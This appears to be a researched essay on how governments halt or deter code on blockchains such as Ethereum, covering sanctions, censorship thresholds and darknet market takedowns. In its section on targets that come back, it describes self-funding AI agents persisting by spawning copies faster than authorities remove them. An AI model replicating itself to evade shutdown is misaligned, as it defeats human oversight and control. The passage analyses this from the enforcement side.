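# How well states have managed to halt code deployed on permissionless networks

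## Permissionless networks, deployed code and the ways to stop it

A permissionless network is one that anyone can join, use and help to run without asking for approval. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrency networks, work this way. People have built payment systems, investment funds and money-laundering tools on such networks, and governments have tried to stop some of these with sanctions, seizures, prosecutions and bans. But the software runs on machines that belong to thousands of people in many countries, so there is no owner whom a court could order to switch it off. Some targets disappeared anyway, while others still run years later with fewer users. The states' record also bears on a newer kind of software, AI agents that hold their own funds and can pay for their own operation without a human sponsor.

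### One record, thousands of copies

A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, and many computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of it. New entries arrive in batches called blocks, and each block carries a short digital fingerprint of the block before it. Altering an old entry would change every later fingerprint, and the other nodes would reject the altered copy.

Getting strangers to agree on the next block is difficult because some of them may cheat. On Bitcoin, miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the block. Ethereum worked like this until September 2022 and has since used a method called proof of stake. To become a validator, a person locks up at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. The software picks one validator at random to propose each block, and other validators check the proposal and vote on it. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in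 *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, put the number of Ethereum nodes at about 7,500. Each node checks every new block against the same rules, such as whether the sender has already spent the money, and stores the block if it passes. If police seized a thousand of these machines, the rest would still hold the full record.

A smart contract is a program stored in this ledger alongside the balances. *Tornado Cash and Blockchain Privacy* (Nadler and Schär, 2023) gives a simple example of a contract that stores one number. Alice sends a transaction to the contract's address, names the function she wants to call and supplies a number. Every node then runs the function, gets the same result and updates its copy of the ledger. Whoever knows an ordinary account's private key, which is a secret number, controls that account. A contract can also hold money, but it has no private key, and the money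 leaves only when the conditions in the code are met. A contract runs only when somebody calls it and somebody pays the fee.

By default, nobody can edit a contract once it is on the chain. *Upgrading smart contracts*, a developer guide on Ethereum's website, describes a popular way around this. Users deal with a "proxy" contract, which stores the balances and the address of a second contract that contains the logic. The proxy forwards every call to that address. Whoever holds the upgrade key, the right to change the address, can therefore replace the program without moving the balances. The holder may be one person, a group whose members must sign jointly, or a DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members decide by token vote). Some projects add a timelock, a compulsory delay between decision and change, so that users who dislike the change can withdraw their money first.

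A judge can order whoever holds a contract's upgrade key to use it. But nobody, including the developers, can change or remove an immutable contract under the chain's existing rules, so ordering them to do so has no effect on the chain. The developers of Tornado Cash, a mixer (a service that pools deposits so that outsiders cannot easily trace withdrawals to depositors), made its contracts immutable in 2020. Brownworth and colleagues note that from then on, even its creators could not interfere with it unless Ethereum itself changed.

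The people who write and adopt Ethereum's rules can break a program that no one can edit, even without intending to. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) warned that a coming upgrade, Glamsterdam, would raise the fees for creating and reading stored data. When engineers replayed past transactions under the new fees, the large majority came out the same, others needed only a higher spending limit, and a few failed even with one, typically because the contract's developers had written a fixed fee assumption into the code. Such a contract can't be repaired if it is immutable. In 2016, Ethereum's rules were changed specifically to take back money that an attacker had drained from The DAO, an investment fund.

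### The path of a transaction

Suppose a user wants to put money into a mixer. She opens its front end, the website or app that turns a click into a properly formatted transaction, and signs the transaction with her key. It usually goes to a public waiting area called the mempool, though she can also send it privately. Block builders, specialists who choose and order transactions to earn as much as possible, put it into a candidate block. They send the block to a block relay, which checks it and reports its builder and payment to the validator due to propose the next block. The validator picks the highest-paying offer, other validators vote on the block, and the nodes store it. Validators can also assemble blocks themselves, but few do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of profits from ordering transactions, cites a measurement showing that over 85 percent of blocks came through builders and relays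 within two months of the switch to proof of stake.

Two more groups are outside the chain: the developers who wrote the code, and the exchanges where people turn tokens into ordinary money. All of these groups can refuse to do something.

| Point | Who could refuse | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Its authors, by ending maintenance or using an upgrade key | Call the contract anyway, if it is immutable |
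| Front end | The site's operator or hosting company | Find a copy of the site, or write the call by hand |
| Block builder | The firm or person filling the block | Wait for another builder's block |
| Block relay | The relay's operator | Wait for a block from a relay that does not filter |
| Proposing validator | The validator whose turn it is | Wait for the next validator |
| Voting validators | Those who check the block | Very little, if most of them refuse |
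| Nodes | Anyone who runs one | Rely on the nodes that accept the block |
| Exchange | The company, when tokens arrive from a listed address | Try another exchange, or sell to a private buyer |

A relay conceals a block's contents from the validator, partly so that the validator cannot reject the block for what is in it. But a validator knows which builders and relays filter, and can deal only with those. A node can easily reject a valid block, but its record of who owns what then differs from the other nodes' records, and if many nodes did this the chain would split in two. Brownworth and colleagues saw no such attempt after the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash.

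Mixers have one more participant, the withdrawal relayer. A user who withdraws to a new address has no ether there to pay the network fee, and sending some from an old address could reveal who she is. The withdrawal relayer pays the fee for her and charges her for the service. Withdrawal relayers are unrelated to block relays.

Block relays may matter less in future. They currently operate outside Ethereum's own rules, but the Glamsterdam upgrade will let builders and validators exchange blocks for payment directly, making relays optional, according to *Glamsterdam*, the upgrade's page on Ethereum's website. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported in late November that the developers had set a date for a public test but not for the main network. *Trustless payments and relays* predicts that relays will survive in some form. The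 upgrade probably changes little for a state that wants certain transactions kept out, since builders will still decide what to exclude, as *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (2026) points out.

### A hidden server is a different target

Darknet markets, online shops that deal largely in illegal goods, are often discussed alongside smart contracts, but they run on ordinary servers whose locations the Tor network conceals. Tor passes traffic through a series of relays (a third sense of that word here) so that no single relay links the two ends. According to the Tor Project, which develops the software, the server first builds anonymous connections to three relays, its "introduction points", and publishes a signed list of them. The visitor's software looks up the list, chooses another relay as a meeting place, and tells the server about it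 through an introduction point. The server and visitor then both connect to the meeting place. The full connection passes through six relays, three chosen by each side, and the visitor never learns the server's network address.

The machine still exists somewhere, though, and someone looks after it. The Tor Project's *Hidden services*, part of the network's technical specification, calls this person the operator, defined as "a person running a hidden service". Police who find the operator or the machine can shut the market down and seize any customer records and money it holds. An immutable contract's address is public and anyone can read its code, but every node runs it, so there is no single host machine for police to find.

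Services that use cryptocurrency can be different kinds of target for enforcement. Nadler and Schär distinguish mixers like Tornado Cash from custodial mixers, where customers send their coins to an operator who promises to send other coins back. A custodial mixer does much the same job, but an operator controls the money, so for enforcement purposes it resembles a darknet market far more than a smart contract.

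### Five things "halting" can mean

People who disagree about whether a state "stopped" a piece of software are often talking about different results. There are five to keep apart:

- Removal: the code no longer exists on the network, or no longer runs there. Switching off a market's server achieves this. For an immutable contract it takes a change to the chain's rules, or the end of the chain.
- Freeze: the assets in the code's control, or tokens that people have taken out of it, can no longer move. The holder of an upgrade key can sometimes do this, and so can the issuer of a stablecoin (a token with a value pegged to a currency such as the dollar) if the token's code allows it.
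- Exclusion: block producers refuse to include certain transactions. Most of the literature calls this censorship, and the usage is looser than it sounds. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), for example, applies the word to a delay of one or more blocks, rather than to a permanent ban.
- Deterrence: people who could still use the code decide not to, because they fear punishment, cannot find the front end, or doubt that an exchange will take their money afterwards.
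- Displacement: the activity moves to a substitute, such as a rival market or a copy of the contract at a new address.

These methods overlap in practice. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026), a study of BNB Chain, a network that grew out of the exchange Binance, describes stablecoin transfers that traders never attempt because the token's own rules might block them. The possibility of a freeze is enough to deter them. BNB Chain also lets only approved builders submit blocks, so exclusion can happen before a validator has a choice.

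A state that cannot remove an immutable contract may still be able to deter people from using it, because removal and deterrence depend on different people. To remove the contract, the state would have to persuade enough validators and node operators to change the chain, and most of them have no dealings with the contract or its users. To deter a user, it has to worry one person, who has a home address, a bank account and probably an account at an exchange that checks identity documents. After the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, the contracts kept working as before, but Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly transactions fell by 72 percent.

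Deterrence can also make a service worse for the people who still use it. A mixer hides each depositor among the others. If the pool holds a thousand equal deposits from different people, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. The odds of a correct match rise as deposits fall, and with only one deposit the match is certain, so each user who stays away slightly reduces the privacy of those who remain. Still, a fall in use at one address is weak evidence of deterrence, since the missing users may have gone elsewhere. A sanction that binds mainly Americans and people in the United States can also be effective without reducing use to zero.

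### Stakeholders

Apart from a flaw in the code, everything that can halt a contract depends on people. Stakeholders are the people whose continued choices keep the code running, reachable or useful, such as users, token holders, withdrawal relayers, builders, validators and developers. How many stakeholders there are, where they live and what they want usually matter more for enforcement than whether anyone can edit the code.

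The total number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard a network is to censor, because a network with thousands of nodes can still rely on a few operators at one step. *SoK* cites one study in which two builders produced over 85 percent of Ethereum's blocks, and another, covering October 2023 to March 2024, in which three produced about 80 percent. A regulator would therefore have few builders to persuade. Even if they all agreed to exclude a transaction, a patient user could still wait for a block from one of the remaining builders.

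Although Ethereum is described as decentralised, its nodes are concentrated in a few places. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025), a survey of 36 cryptocurrency networks, placed about 79 percent of Ethereum's active nodes in Europe and North America by one method of discovering them and about 90 percent by another. Many nodes also run on rented machines. Of the 6,934 nodes in *Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping* (2026), 2,766, or 40 percent, were hosted by three companies: Amazon's AWS, Hetzner of Germany and OVH of France. Governments can give orders to all three, but a node's owner can set it up again with another host, so such an order might disrupt the network without stopping it.

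Motives are the hardest to observe. A builder motivated by money will presumably drop a transaction once the legal risk exceeds the fee, whereas one who believes that nobody should filter transactions may keep including them at a loss. Brownworth and colleagues found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower priority fees (the tips users add for faster service) than other blocks, and concluded that those who included the transactions acted on philosophical grounds. That conclusion seems too strong, because a builder who has given the matter no thought would also include whatever pays, and the same researchers allow that some participants may have believed the sanctions did not apply to them. The blocks would look the same whether the builder acted out of conviction, inertia or a reading of the law, though a prosecutor would have to handle each case differently.

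Whether displacement works also depends on users. Nadler and Schär warn that banning one contract address invites a game of "whack-a-mole", since anyone can copy the public code and launch it at a new address. But copying the code does not bring its users along. *Upgrading smart contracts* lists persuading users to switch as the last step when developers move their own project to a new contract, and for a token they also have to get exchanges to switch. Someone who copies a banned mixer faces the same task with less goodwill, and starts with an empty pool that provides no anonymity until other people deposit.

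## Theory: how many participants must comply before code stops

Before blockchains, governments usually controlled networks by giving orders to intermediary companies. In *Internet Points of Control* (2003), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain discussed a Pennsylvania law that made internet providers block their customers' access to child abuse images on other people's servers. The state often could not reach whoever ran those servers, but it could reach the provider, which carried everything its customers opened. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued more generally in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that a government that cannot reach a foreign seller can put pressure on local banks, card companies and search engines. They added that control need not be perfect, since making something expensive or awkward keeps most people away from it.

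Smart contracts can replace some of these middlemen. In *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), the computer scientists Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi designed contracts that pay for a leaked secret, a stolen key or a physical crime only on proof, so criminals who distrust each other would need nobody to hold the payment. For a physical crime, the contract still needs a news feed to confirm that the crime took place, and whoever runs the feed could refuse to supply it. As a remedy, Juels, Kosba and Shi suggested building chains on which a group of authorities could remove a contract, which would add a point of control.

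Ethereum has no small group whose compliance would stop code. Its validators take turns deciding which transactions go into the ledger, so one that refuses a user's transaction delays it by only 12 seconds, until the next validator's turn. An internet provider that refuses a customer, by contrast, cuts her off until she finds another provider.

### Leaving a transaction out

Suppose the producers of a share *c* of all blocks leave a transaction out, and everyone else includes it. If the software picks producers at random, the transaction has a chance of 1 − *c* of getting into any given block. The chance that it gets in at exactly the *k*th block is *c*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *c*), and averaging *k* over these chances gives an expected wait of 1/(1 − *c*) blocks. Ethereum has one block slot every 12 seconds, which leads to these times:

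| Share of blocks that exclude the transaction | Average wait | Time by which 95 percent get in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 blocks, 24 seconds | 1 minute |
| 0.9 | 10 blocks, 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.99 | 100 blocks, 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 0.999 | 1,000 blocks, 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |

Raising compliance from zero to 90 percent adds less than two minutes to the wait. Each further tenfold cut in the number of holdouts makes the wait ten times longer, but it becomes endless only when everyone complies (*c* = 1). On Bitcoin, where a block takes ten minutes on average, 99 percent compliance would mean a wait of nearly 17 hours.

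The share is measured in blocks, not people. If Ethereum's two largest builders, whose joint share *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* puts at more than 80 percent, both refused a transaction, it would wait about five blocks on average, or one minute. Refusals at different points multiply, so if half the validators also independently declined blocks from anyone who doesn't filter, the wait would double to two minutes. The formula is a simplification, since one builder may win many blocks in a row and a user may offer too low a fee. Neither changes the basic pattern, and measurements after the Tornado Cash sanctions also showed delays rather than a stop.

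Delays from partial compliance could ruin a contract with tight deadlines while barely affecting one without them. Someone withdrawing from a mixer can usually wait an hour, but a bid in an auction that closes in an hour would miss the deadline about 5 percent of the time at *c* = 0.99 and 74 percent of the time at *c* = 0.999.

Buying a delay is also cheap in theory. A producer who cares only about money will drop a transaction for slightly more than its tip, and *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* puts the cost for the median transaction of late 2025 at €0.10 per block, including the overhead of paying the bribe. That comes to €720 a day for one transaction. But the user can make the bribe more expensive by raising her tip, and the delay lasts only as long as every producer accepts the bribe. If one in a hundred refuses, the transaction gets in after 20 minutes on average.

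### Rejecting the block that contains it

Producers can go further and refuse to build on any block that contains the transaction. Bitcoin's software treats the chain with the most computing work behind it as the true one. If a coalition with 60 percent of the computing power follows this policy and an outside miner includes the transaction, the coalition ignores his block and extends the one before it. The coalition's branch will eventually overtake the other. Every node then switches to it, which removes the transaction from the chain, and the outsider loses his block reward. Other miners can expect this, so they have good reason to leave the transaction out as well. If the same 60 percent only left it out of their own blocks, it would get in after two and a half blocks on average.

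A complete stop requires a little over half of the computing power, provided that the majority also rejects other participants' blocks that break the ban. Ethereum's threshold is similar but is measured in stake, the ether that validators have locked up. A committee of roughly 30,000 validators votes on each block, which stands if a majority supports it. In practice slightly less than a majority is enough, because the software gives timely blocks extra weight. Blocks become final, or practically irreversible, once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for them. A coalition with between half and two-thirds could keep a transaction out, but could not finalise its own chain until some of the others voted with it or lost enough stake to penalties for not participating. In 2016 Ethereum's developers prepared a refusal of this kind to trap the money taken from The DAO, but dropped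 it because of a flaw.

A minority of miners can sometimes keep a transaction out by publicly threatening to boycott any block that contains it, a tactic called a "feather fork" that Yeo and Zhang (2025) discuss in *Rational Censorship Attack*. Suppose the boycotters have 20 percent of the computing power and will give up as soon as someone else extends the offending block. To erase it, they must find the next two blocks themselves, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. A miner who includes the transaction therefore has a 4 percent chance of losing his block reward. Bitcoin's reward is currently 3.125 bitcoin plus fees, so his expected loss is at least 0.125 bitcoin, about $7,000 at the price in early December 2026. Hardly any transaction pays a fee that large. But the boycotters waste their own computing power whenever they fail, so other miners may not believe the threat.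 A legal order might make it more credible, since miners who face prison for giving up would probably continue the boycott.

### Would a majority form?

Yeo and Zhang argue that a majority could form without outside pressure because excluding other validators is profitable. In their model, anyone can post a small contract on the chain that invites validators to join a coalition and declare their voting power. The contract closes once the declared power reaches a threshold of at least half. At an agreed time, the members start ignoring all messages and blocks from everyone else and share the block rewards among themselves.

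A validator with 2 percent of the voting power earns 2/60 of the rewards, or 3.3 percent, if it joins a coalition that holds 60 percent. It earns nothing if the coalition forms without it, and still earns 2 percent if no coalition forms. Joining is therefore never worse than staying out, and Yeo and Zhang prove that joining and truthfully declaring one's voting power is an equilibrium. They compare the result to a tragedy of the commons, because a validator that tries to join may still arrive too late and earn nothing. Penalties do little to deter coalitions, since the coalition decides which blocks count and can ignore any block that imposes a penalty.

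The proof requires that validators care only about rewards, that they sign up in a random order, and that no single validator is large enough to be indispensable to a coalition. It also requires that everyone know how many validators a coalition can exclude before the public notices and the currency's price falls. Yeo and Zhang assume that the coalition stays below that number, so its members never lose money from being detected.

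Yeo revisited this last assumption in *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026), which divides validators into a few "whales" with large stakes and many "minnows" with small ones. If being detected would cost the coalition enough, it has to admit a minimum number of members so that it excludes few enough validators to go unnoticed. That requirement can make the attack unprofitable for the whales.

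In an invented example, two large validators each hold 20 percent of the stake, small ones share the other 60 percent, and a coalition must admit validators in random order until it includes four-fifths of them. Both large validators get in 64 percent of the time and then collect 45 percent of the rewards between them. In 32 percent of cases only one gets in, and it collects 29 percent while the other gets nothing. In the remaining 4 percent neither gets in, and they usually earn nothing. On average the two collect about 39 percent of the rewards, less than the 40 percent they would have earned honestly. They lose more when they are left out than they gain when they get in, because a coalition that includes nearly everyone has little extra to share.

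Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations with real stake data, grouping Ethereum's roughly one million validators by owner into 10,040 units. Large stakers lost money once a coalition needed more than 5,781 members. On Solana, another proof-of-stake chain, they lost money once it needed more than 425 out of 1,397. Without the large stakers, small stakers would struggle to reach half the stake. Jiang and colleagues conclude that some concentration of power may protect a chain against this kind of attack.

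Large participants can lead exclusion instead of resisting it, and which they do seems to depend on what they are paid for. In *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025), a miner can include a transaction for a fee now or exclude it for a chance at a larger fee later, which he collects only if the transaction stays out and he mines the deciding block. If the later fee is 20 times the first, excluding the transaction is the better choice only for a miner with more than 5 percent of the computing power, so larger miners start excluding first.

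### When the coalition comes from a law

Neither pair of incentives describes a court order or a sanction very well, and Yeo and Zhang treat exclusion by governments as a separate subject. A validator who obeys a sanction gives up a small tip to avoid a penalty, not to earn a bigger share of the rewards. If the tip is €1 and the penalty €10,000, a one in ten thousand chance of punishment would cancel the gain from including the transaction.

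The random order of joining also fits badly, because a regulator will probably begin with the largest companies it can reach. In the figures that Jiang and colleagues collected, the seven largest names held 50.5 percent of staked ether: Lido, Binance, ether.fi, Coinbase, Kraken, Figment and Blockdaemon. Persuading them would be harder than the short list suggests, because they operate under different legal systems and Lido, which accounts for 22.3 percent, spreads its stake over many separate operators.

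The cost of detection is harder to judge. A sanction is public, so the coalition cannot hide, and any fall in the price of ether would hit the whales hardest. In the model, this would deter them from joining. Under a legal order they can't simply decline, but they can go to court, lobby or move abroad. I expect the cost of detection to lead to political resistance more than to noncompliance.

The kind of compliance matters more than the number of validators who comply. Leaving a transaction out of one's own blocks costs a validator little and needs no coordination. Voting against other validators' blocks because they include the transaction is risky when few others do it, since validators lose their voting reward if they vote against the winning chain. Once more than half of the stake votes this way, the risk shifts to validators who include the transaction. A state that got 90 percent of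 validators to filter only their own blocks could therefore delay the transaction by just two minutes, while a rule that made 55 percent reject other validators' blocks containing it could stop it completely.

### Forcing builders to include

Ethereum researchers have proposed a rule against the weaker kind of exclusion. Under fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or FOCIL, a small committee of validators watches the waiting transactions. Each member lists some that should go into the block, so one willing member is enough to get a transaction listed. The builder must include the listed transactions, and other validators vote against a block that ignores the lists.

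The FOCIL proposal has 16 committee members per block. If 99 percent of validators refuse to list a transaction, the chance that all 16 refuse is 0.99^16, or 85 percent. At least one member lists it in the other 15 percent of blocks, so the average wait falls from 20 minutes to about 80 seconds. This assumes that builders obey the lists and that most voters enforce them. A builder under a legal order would have to choose between breaking the law and losing the block. A majority that wants to reject the transaction can ignore the lists, so FOCIL offers no protection against this stronger kind of exclusion.

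*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* also objects that committee members lose nothing by leaving a transaction off their lists, so someone could bribe the whole committee for less than €2 per block. Its alternative, FairFIL, proposed in July 2026, makes each builder publish the transactions it has left out, and a committee checks that the list is complete. The next builder must include those transactions or forfeit its entire block reward. A builder can still delay a transaction by one block, but a longer delay costs roughly ten times as much as under the earlier proposals. However, the analysis covers only bribes no larger than a block reward, and a threat of prison can outweigh that.

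No Ethereum upgrade is now certain to include either rule. The Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026) reported in January that developers had moved FOCIL out of Glamsterdam to keep that upgrade small. By April, according to its *checkpoint 9* (2026), they had made FOCIL a main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá. *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* counted prototypes in 8 of 11 versions of Ethereum's software, and contributors to Lido backed FOCIL. *Hegotá*, the upgrade's page on Ethereum's website, gave an unconfirmed date of the second quarter of 2027.

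Worries about quantum computers then weakened support for FOCIL. Ribeiro (2026) reported in late November, in *Atualização Glamsterdam do Ethereum finalmente ganha data*, that opposition had grown and developers had postponed a decision. One researcher who had long campaigned for FOCIL now wanted to prioritise quantum-resistant signatures. On 3 December the developers agreed to drop FOCIL from Hegotá, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026). FOCIL's champions led the withdrawal, and all six teams behind the software that executes transactions supported it, citing the rule's complexity and lack of readiness. Formal approval was due the following week.

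### Targets that come back

The waiting formula applies to a contract that stays where it is. Other targets disappear and return as new copies, so stopping them depends on how quickly the copies appear. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that a family of copies of a self-funding AI agent persists when new copies start faster than existing ones are taken down.

Suppose each copy starts another every 20 days on average, a rate of 0.05 per day, and investigators shut each one down after 25 days on average, a rate of 0.04. The population grows by about 1 percent a day, so 100 copies become roughly 3,800 in a year. If investigators cut the average time to shutdown to 10 days, the population shrinks by about 5 percent a day, and the expected number falls below one after three months.

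Chance matters when there are few copies. If copies survive and multiply independently, a population that starts from one copy at the first pair of rates still dies out with probability 0.04/0.05, or 80 percent. Starting from ten copies, the probability is about 11 percent. Acting early therefore helps a lot, even against code that would otherwise spread faster than police could remove it.

The police may also be able to shut down only a fixed number of copies a day, however many exist. If they can shut down four a day, and every 20 copies produce one new copy a day, the population shrinks below 80 copies and grows above 80. Copies are rarely independent, though. If they all rent servers from one company, a single order can remove them all at once.

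Qu and colleagues give no measured values for either rate, so their condition identifies what to look for but doesn't predict whether the state or the code will prevail. It does suggest that a state can try to influence both rates. An agent that earns enough to cover its computing, tools and fees may still depend on one server or one account, and shutting that down stops the agent however much money it has. An agent that can rent new servers and transfer its keys and memory survives the loss of any one server, but each copy must still earn enough to cover its expenses. Higher costs or fewer willing hosts would slow the creation of new copies without anyone having to find the existing ones.

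For markets and mixers, the rate of new copies should include only those that attract users, because an empty copy replaces nothing.

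## Darknet market seizures: trade before and after

Since 2013, police have repeatedly closed darknet markets by finding their operators or servers, and each time many buyers and sellers have moved to other markets. It is harder to tell whether seizures also reduce the trade. Researchers have compared sales, vendors and Bitcoin payments before and after closures to find out.

### How police reached the markets

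Silk Road, the first successful darknet market, opened in February 2011. Vendors, mostly drug dealers, listed their goods there, and the site held each payment in escrow until the buyer confirmed delivery. Van Wegberg and Verburgh's *Lost in the Dream?* (2018) recounts how investigators bought drugs on the site and infiltrated it with new accounts and the accounts of users they had turned. An FBI agent later told the court that the login page had leaked the server's address. In October 2013 the FBI arrested the operator, Ross Ulbricht, while he was logged in as administrator. US authorities seized more than $33 million in bitcoin, according to Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017).

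Former Silk Road administrators and vendors launched a successor, Silk Road 2.0, by early November. A year later, in Operation Onymous, agencies from the United States and 16 European countries closed it and several smaller markets, arrested 17 people, and seized about $1.3 million in bitcoin, cash, precious metals and drugs. Soska and Christin note in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (2015) that one member of Silk Road 2.0's staff was an undercover agent. Police have revealed much less about how they found the other markets' servers.

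In July 2017 the FBI and the Dutch police closed two markets, one after the other. AlphaBay was the largest, with more than 40,000 vendors and 200,000 buyers by the US government's count. According to US court filings, its early welcome emails had contained the personal email address of Alexandre Cazes, one of its administrators. Police in Thailand arrested him, and the FBI seized AlphaBay's servers but kept the seizure quiet for two weeks. Many AlphaBay users moved to a smaller market, Hansa, which the Dutch police already controlled. A tip about the location of Hansa's server had started a year-long investigation that ended with the arrest of its administrators in Germany. The Dutch police copied the servers and ran the market for 27 days. They switched off the encryption of private messages, read customers' street addresses, and closed the site on 20 July.

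Hydra, which served mainly Russian-speaking countries, was far bigger than any of these, handling an estimated 80 percent of all cryptocurrency spent on darknet markets in 2021. (A small market that closed in Operation Onymous had the same name.) In April 2022 German police seized its servers in Germany and $25 million in bitcoin, according to the IRS's *U.S. and German law enforcement investigation leads to shutdown* (2022). US prosecutors charged Dmitry Pavlov, a Russian resident whose company had allegedly hosted the servers.

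More recently, police have used closures as a first step towards arresting customers. In 2024 Dutch police identified the administrators of Bohemia, arrested two and seized more than €8 million in cryptocurrency (Lahousse, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*, 2026). In June 2025 police closed Archetyp, which had more than 600,000 users and kept its servers in the Netherlands. German prosecutors charged its alleged founder in August 2026, and n-tv put the market's turnover at €330 million (*31-Jähriger soll mit Drogen-Plattform Hunderte Millionen Euro umgesetzt haben*, 2026). Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, pursued people who had traded on Archetyp, Bohemia and three other closed markets. Police in 14 countries made 354 arrests and seized more than $234 million in cryptocurrency and cash (King, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces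 arrests*, 2026), about seven times what the FBI announced after closing Silk Road.

### Estimating sales from outside

Market operators rarely publish their sales, so researchers estimate them from what the sites show. Soska and Christin logged in to 35 markets by hand and used a program to copy the pages, 1,908 times in all, mostly between 2013 and 2015. They estimated sales for 16 of these markets from customer reviews, which many markets required after every purchase. They counted each review as one unit sold at the listed price. This gives a minimum, because some buyers ordered several units.

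A vendor who runs out of stock often sets a very high price, occasionally millions of dollars, because deleting the listing would also delete its reviews. Even one such price could badly distort the total, so Soska and Christin ignored prices above $10,000 and any far from the listing's median.

Markets were also often offline, and the program missed pages. Soska and Christin used a method from wildlife counts to estimate how many reviews they had missed. If one visit captures *M* reviews, a second captures *n* reviews from the same period, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly *nM*/*m*. With 600 reviews on the first visit, 500 on the second and 400 in common, the estimate is 750. On Agora, one of the less reliable markets, a single visit typically captured less than half of the reviews, but ten or more visits usually captured about 90 percent.

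Court evidence later made it possible to check a few of the estimates. Ulbricht's ledger implied commissions of about $1.2 million a year, close to the earlier estimate of $1.1 million from reviews. The administrator of Silk Road 2.0 told an undercover agent that monthly sales were $6 million to $8 million, also close to the estimate.

Researchers follow vendors from one market to another by matching usernames and PGP keys. Vendors publish these encryption keys so that customers can write to them privately, and the keys also serve as proof of identity. Soska and Christin used this method to reduce 29,258 vendor accounts to 9,386 sellers. The method undercounts migration because a vendor who changes both name and key looks like a new person.

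Researchers can also measure darknet trade from Bitcoin's public ledger, without relying on reviews. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) uses data from Chainalysis, a company that groups Bitcoin addresses likely to belong to the same owner and identifies some of the owners. The data cover 31 markets and 133 million transactions from 2011 to 2019. This method captures buyers as well as vendors, but misses payments in Monero, a currency designed to prevent such tracing.

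### How quickly trade came back

Silk Road's sales were about $300,000 a day in the summer of 2013. Soska and Christin have no sales data for the weeks around its seizure, so they could not measure how far sales first fell. When they resumed measuring in October, a rival called Black Market Reloaded had already picked up much of the trade. That market and Sheep, another that traders had moved to, closed within weeks, and Sheep's operator apparently stole the customers' money. Even so, by late January 2014, less than four months after the seizure, total sales across the markets were far higher than before it. They later peaked at about $650,000 a day.

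Operation Onymous had a clearer effect. Soska and Christin found that sales were back to more than half their previous level within weeks, but their data became unreliable soon afterwards. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed five large markets for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it, using pages that an independent researcher had collected. The number of reviews fell for about nine weeks, including on Agora and Evolution, the two markets that police had not seized. It then rose well above its earlier peak. Prices hardly changed, which suggests that buyers never faced a serious shortage.

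The independent researcher's collection had anywhere from zero to four copies of a market in a week, so some of the later rise could reflect fuller data. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni judged the data too uneven for a formal test of the change, so they relied on longer trends.

They also checked which dealers were still selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards. Some dealers would have left anyway. Soska and Christin found that half of all sellers disappeared within 220 days, and if they leave at a steady rate, that gives a rough baseline for ordinary turnover:

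| Dealers active just before Onymous | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both kinds of market | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| Expected from ordinary turnover | 92% | 84% | 77% |

On the markets that stayed open, more dealers than usual were missing after four weeks, but by twelve weeks the loss was no greater than ordinary turnover. Some dealers seem to have stopped and then returned. The 8 percent figure for dealers on the closed markets may overstate the deterrent effect, because dealers who changed names, chose a smaller market or went back to selling offline would all count as having quit.

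ElBahrawy and colleagues looked at 24 closures and reported the fastest recovery of all. Total trading volume took an average of nine days to recover, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, 85 percent of the expected number of regular users were trading on another market. Two-thirds of those who migrated chose the same market, usually one of the largest. The typical migrant had traded $3,883, compared with $387 for the typical user who did not move, so closures mainly drove away casual customers.

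The nine-day figure calls for some caution because volume may still have been below its old level when ElBahrawy and colleagues detected a recovery. They relied on an indicator that stock traders use to spot changes in momentum, which compares a 12-week average with a 26-week average. An upturn in that indicator shows only that volume has started to rise relative to its recent trend.

### The missing comparison

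The seized sites stopped operating, even when their names were reused. Silk Road 2.0 was a new site under an old name, and a former administrator revived AlphaBay's name in 2021, but neither could restore the balances that police had taken. The usual conclusion from these studies, that takedowns fail because the markets come back, is therefore about total trade. Soska and Christin found no evidence that takedowns were effective and suggested that governments look at alternatives such as reducing demand. But a return to the old level of trade is weak evidence of failure when trade was growing before the raid.

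*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* used almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets to test for both a sudden drop in the number of vendors and a change in the rate of growth. The study found 627 fewer vendors after Operation Onymous, with no significant change in growth. Suppose the markets had 2,000 vendors and were gaining 100 a month. After losing 627, they would be back to 2,000 in a little over six months. Without the operation, they would have had more than 2,600 by then, and if growth really stayed the same, they would never make up the difference.

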